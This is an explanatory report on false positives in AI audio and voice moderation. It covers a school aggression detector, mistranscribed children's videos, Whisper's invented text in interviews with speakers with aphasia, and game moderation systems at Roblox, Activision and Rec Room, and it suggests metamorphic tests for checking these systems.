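White noise has equal power at every frequency and a flatness of 1. If a sound has four frequency bands with powers of 81, 1, 1 and 1, the geometric mean is 3 and the ordinary mean is 21, so the flatness is 3/21, or about 0.14. A hoarse scream is closer to white noise, while a clear spoken vowel is closer to the four-band example. Laughing, coughing and singing also showed some whitening and a flatter spectral tilt than normal speech, which may be why the detector reacted to them.

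In the paired sessions, two students regularly set off the detector by laughing, singing or speaking. Every speaking voice that triggered it belonged to a female student, which fits the finding about pitch, since women's voices are usually higher. But very high shrieks and quietly expressed anger often failed to trigger it.

Sound Intelligence suggested that the device missed the shrieks because it may not process the highest frequencies and because shrieks may resemble the baby cries that the company had labeled non-aggressive in its training data. The company accepted that the detector is imperfect but maintained that it is a valuable early warning system when properly calibrated and tested in real situations.

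Kao and Gillum call their work an initial exploration and don't treat 565 triggers in two hours as a typical rate. They could not count the times the detector correctly stayed silent, because a continuous recording of people talking over each other has no clear boundaries between sounds. Acted screams may also differ from real ones. The features they measured are not exactly those the product uses, so their analysis shows which properties correlate with alarms but not which cause them.

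A metamorphic test could get closer to the cause, because it changes one property at a time. Suppose a laugh triggers the detector. A tester could make one version of the laugh with only the pitch lowered, and another with only some of the high frequencies filtered out. If only the first change stops the alarm, pitch is the likely cause for that laugh. Both versions should still sound non-aggressive, though listeners would have to confirm that. For the two students whose voices kept triggering the device, the natural metamorphic relation is that a calm sentence should be classified as non-aggressive whoever says it.

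The product's design also implies a stricter relation. Sound Intelligence told ProPublica that the product does not use volume as a feature, because volume depends on the speaker's distance. Playing the same laugh more quietly should therefore leave the result unchanged, if the laugh stays far enough above the background and neither version overloads the microphone. Overloading distorts the sound, and a distorted voice can resemble a strained one. Kao and Gillum discarded paired recordings with substantial distortion of this kind.

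The test is now seven years old, and the software may have changed. The AI Incident Database's entry on this detector, *Incident 404*, lists two places that reportedly deployed it, Rock Hill Schools and Pinecrest Academy Horizon, but relies on two ProPublica articles.

### Swear words in children's videos

Speech recognizers can also transcribe ordinary speech as offensive words. In *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022) collected 7,013 English videos from popular children's channels on YouTube and examined automatic transcripts from YouTube and Amazon's speech service.

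They first built a list of 1,301 words unsuitable for children. Many of these are harmless in context, such as the "ho" of Santa Claus, so they picked out 16 that are inappropriate in any context. Nearly one in ten videos had at least one of the 16 in a transcript. Two annotators listened to 100 randomly chosen passages in which a transcript contained one of five of these words, and the audio never contained the word. For those five words, this result makes it unlikely that more than about 3% of the cases were real.

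Most of the published examples are misheard words, such as "crab" transcribed as "crap" and "brave like Heracles" as "rape like Heracles". Some videos without any speech also got transcripts, and a few of those transcripts contained hateful language.

The counts for the 16 words add up to 813 for Amazon's recognizer and 57 for YouTube's. Amazon's transcripts had about 27 such cases per 100 videos on Ryan's World, which is built around a child, and about 5 per 100 on Sesame Street, though the videos may also differ in length. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that background music, baby talk, children's speech, non-native English speakers, and songs and rhymes contribute to the errors, but they did not measure how much each contributes.

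Discarding low-confidence words would leave many of these errors in place, because Amazon's service often gave the wrong word a high confidence score. Ramesh and colleagues instead tried using language models to choose a replacement from similar-looking or similar-sounding words. The best model fixed about 25% of Amazon's errors and 28% of YouTube's. Language models can also rank the offensive word higher, as one of them did when it completed "I love" with "porn" rather than "corn".

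The study measured transcripts rather than moderation decisions, so it doesn't show that anyone received a penalty. A text classifier might let "if you like this crap keep on watching" through. But Ramesh and colleagues also published 652 such snippets with their correct transcripts, so an operator of a cascade can run its text classifier on both versions of each snippet and count how often it flags only the wrong one. That would show how many misheard words become false positives, though not how often recognizers mishear words.

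A tester could test the suspected causes separately by keeping the child's voice and removing the music, then keeping the music and having an adult read the same words. Neither change alters what is said, so the transcript should stay the same, including any offensive words.

### Invented sentences in interviews

Whisper, the recognizer that invented text for many recordings of non-speech sound in the laboratory, also invents text when transcribing ordinary conversation. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested it on nearly 40 hours of interviews in which people described their lives, told fairy tales or explained pictures. Some of the 437 speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and makes speaking harder.

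The researchers cut the interviews into 13,140 segments, each about a sentence long, and ran every segment through OpenAI's transcription service twice in spring 2023. Invented passages tended to differ between runs, so they looked for segments whose two transcripts disagreed and contained extra words, then checked those by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. They probably missed some, because this method could not detect an invention that was identical in both transcripts.

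Whisper produced 312 transcripts with invented text from the 187 segments, and 38% of those transcripts contained something harmful. The largest group, 19%, included violence, sexual innuendo or demeaning stereotypes. Others contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, or text that sounded like a video presenter. In one case, a speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller".

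The 19% matters most for a moderation filter. It is about 59 of the 26,280 transcripts, or roughly 1 in 440. If a text classifier flagged all 59, this error alone would produce a false positive rate of about 0.2%. In the earlier calculation for rare harmful speech, half of all flags would be correct at a false positive rate less than half as high. A real classifier would probably flag fewer of the transcripts, since some of the passages are only mildly offensive.

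Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from other speakers. The gap remained when Koenecke and colleagues compared speakers of similar age, sex, race and education. They suspect that pauses cause the gap, because stretches without speech made up 41% of the recordings from speakers with aphasia and 15% of the others. Something else about the speech may also matter. In their statistical model, increasing the share of pauses from 15% to 41% raises the odds of invented text by about 28%, while having aphasia raises them by about 44% even with the same share of pauses, though the second estimate is less certain.

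By December 2023, Whisper still invented text for only 12 of the 187 segments. Chance alone could not explain such a large drop, since 125 of the 187 had failed in both earlier runs. Koenecke and colleagues attribute the drop to an update to Whisper. They also tried the 187 segments on services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI and found no comparable inventions. That comparison favors the other five services, because Whisper had already failed on these segments.

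A follow-up by the same group removes that bias. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (2026), Mei, Choi and colleagues ran all six services on 6,185 longer segments and again found invented text only in Whisper's transcripts. They confirmed 56 cases, 53 of them from speakers with aphasia. The transcripts date from October 2023, before the update.

Mei and colleagues also made small edits to some of the recordings, such as adding a few seconds of silence at the end. This is the same metamorphic relation as in the laboratory tests that added sound or silence around speech. The edited files produced 85 inventions for speakers with aphasia and 65 for speakers without it. The unedited recordings had yielded only 3 confirmed inventions for speakers without aphasia, so small edits were enough to expose the problem in their speech too.

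Speech recognizers still invent text. *HALAS* (2026), a collection of errors that people marked in the output of several modern recognizers, includes invented text from all three of the newer Whisper models it covers. On average, a recognizer's ten most frequently invented phrases account for 55% of its inventions. Whisper is still widely used. Fortune (2024) reported that it was built into call centers, voice assistants and other products, and Zolkepli put downloads of one version at about 4.6 million a month in 2026.

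### What game companies publish

Voice moderation in games acts on millions of ordinary conversations, and someone can lose voice chat because of a false positive. Roblox (2025) describes penalties that range from a brief warning to the loss of voice chat for people who keep breaking the rules. It reports a 1% false positive rate for its classifier.

Roblox chooses that false positive rate when it sets the threshold. *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) reports that, at that rate, the second version caught 59.1% of harmful English speech, up from 30.9% for the first, and the third version catches 67.9%. Over two years, the company has used the model's improvements to catch more violations at the same false positive rate, though it could have used some of them to reduce false positives instead.

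Roblox reports what share of its flags are correct in each language, but these figures are also hard to compare. The share is 94.9% for Polish and 68.5% for English, even though the false positive rate is 1% for both. Most of the difference arises because about 20% of the Polish test clips must have been harmful, compared with about 3% of the English ones.

Roblox's latest classifier has a category for disruptive audio, but Roblox left that category out of the evaluation. The published figures therefore don't show how often the classifier labels harmless sounds, such as a barking dog or a burst of static, as disruptive.

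An average false positive rate of 1% also doesn't show how the errors are spread across players. If errors were random, a player who contributed 100 harmless clips would have a 63% chance of at least one false positive. If the classifier instead misclassified the same few voices every time, those few players would get all the false positives. The ProPublica test, in which two students set off the detector repeatedly, suggests that the second pattern is possible. A company could show which pattern occurs by publishing how false positives are distributed across players, and a tester could check by having many people say the same harmless sentences.

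Other companies' reported results reveal less about false positives. Call of Duty uses Modulate's ToxMod, which analyzes voices directly. Olaizola Rosenblat (2025) reports in *Hearing the Problem* that exposure to severe toxic voice chat fell by about half after ToxMod's wider release, and that player retention in moderated lobbies rose by 28%. Roblox says that US abuse reports per hour of speech fell by more than half after it introduced its first classifier and notifications. These results suggest that moderation works, but they don't measure false positives, since a system that muted everyone would also eliminate toxic speech. The rise in retention is weak evidence that false positives did not drive many players away, though a small group could still have left for that reason.

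ToxMod first checks for early signals, then analyzes the conversation more closely in a second stage if it finds them. According to Modulate's chief executive, these signals include shouting, crying and someone becoming unusually quiet. Shouting was also the main source of false positives in the school test. In ToxMod, a harmless shout should lead only to closer analysis, which reduces the player's privacy somewhat but doesn't lead to a penalty unless the second stage also errs. Modulate's *Voice Chat Moderation Is More Than Mere Transcription* credits the analysis of tone, including how friends respond to each other, with "massively reducing our false positive rate". The corresponding test keeps a shouted joke unchanged but replaces the friends' laughter with silence. This may change the correct label, so a tester should first ask listeners whether the joke still sounds friendly.

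Human review can catch some errors before anyone is punished. According to PC Gamer's *Call of Duty enlists AI to eavesdrop on voice chat*, Activision, the game's publisher, said at the launch that the system only submits reports and does not issue bans. However, Olaizola Rosenblat explains ToxMod with an invented scenario in which the system temporarily restricts a player's communication while a moderator reviews the case. If a system works this way, a false positive affects the player even if the moderator later corrects it.

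In Unity's *Taking aim at disruptive behavior in Rogue Company*, a studio that uses Unity's voice moderation product explains that false positives lead to appeals and extra work. The studio at first counted profanity toward its toxicity scores, then tuned the filters to find a better balance. Appeals would be useful data on false positives, but they undercount them because some players never appeal.

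### Players who say they did nothing wrong

Most public evidence of wrongful penalties comes from players. In *Voice chat moderation AI frequently hallucinates, resulting in a false ban* (2026), a post on Roblox's developer forum, a user reports being repeatedly warned and then banned from voice chat after normal conversation. One of the post's steps for reproducing the problem is to say "potato chips". Nobody appears to have confirmed the report, and the recording is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the words, the voice, the microphone or something else in the conversation caused the penalties. Some banned players also suspect that other users reported them in bad faith.

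Anyone can test this claim on the classifier that Roblox has released, although the version on the platform may behave differently. Several people could record "potato chips" and a few similar phrases on different microphones, and the classifier should label every recording benign. If it flags only one person's recordings, the voice or the microphone is a more likely cause than the words.

Complaints about music are harder to judge. In another thread, *Roblox keeps community striking my VC*, a user says that even instrumental music leads to warnings. But a reply quotes a Roblox rule against "excessive loudness, screaming, or harsh noises" that disrupt others' experience, so a warning for loud music may be correct even if the music has no words. A fair test would add quiet music behind a friendly remark and check that the label stays benign. Turning the music up is not label-preserving on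 this platform, because the rule prohibits excessive loudness.

The company behind the game Rec Room dismisses many such complaints. Its *State of Voice Moderation* says that about 1 in 135,000 people is banned for toxic voice chat. It rejects excuses such as "I didn't say anything" and "It was just a mic echo", but concedes that detection is not perfect. The low ban rate limits how many people can have been wrongly banned, but not the share of bans that were wrong. The company also refers to its false discovery rate, which measures that share.

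Unlike the others, the echo excuse describes a mistake about who spoke. If a player's microphone picks up someone else's threat from a loudspeaker, the classifier is right to label the clip harmful, but the system is wrong to blame the player whose microphone sent it. To test for this, an operator could add a faint, delayed copy of one player's abusive remark to another player's harmless speech. The system should still penalize only the first player. A test that checks only the classifier's label would miss the mistake.
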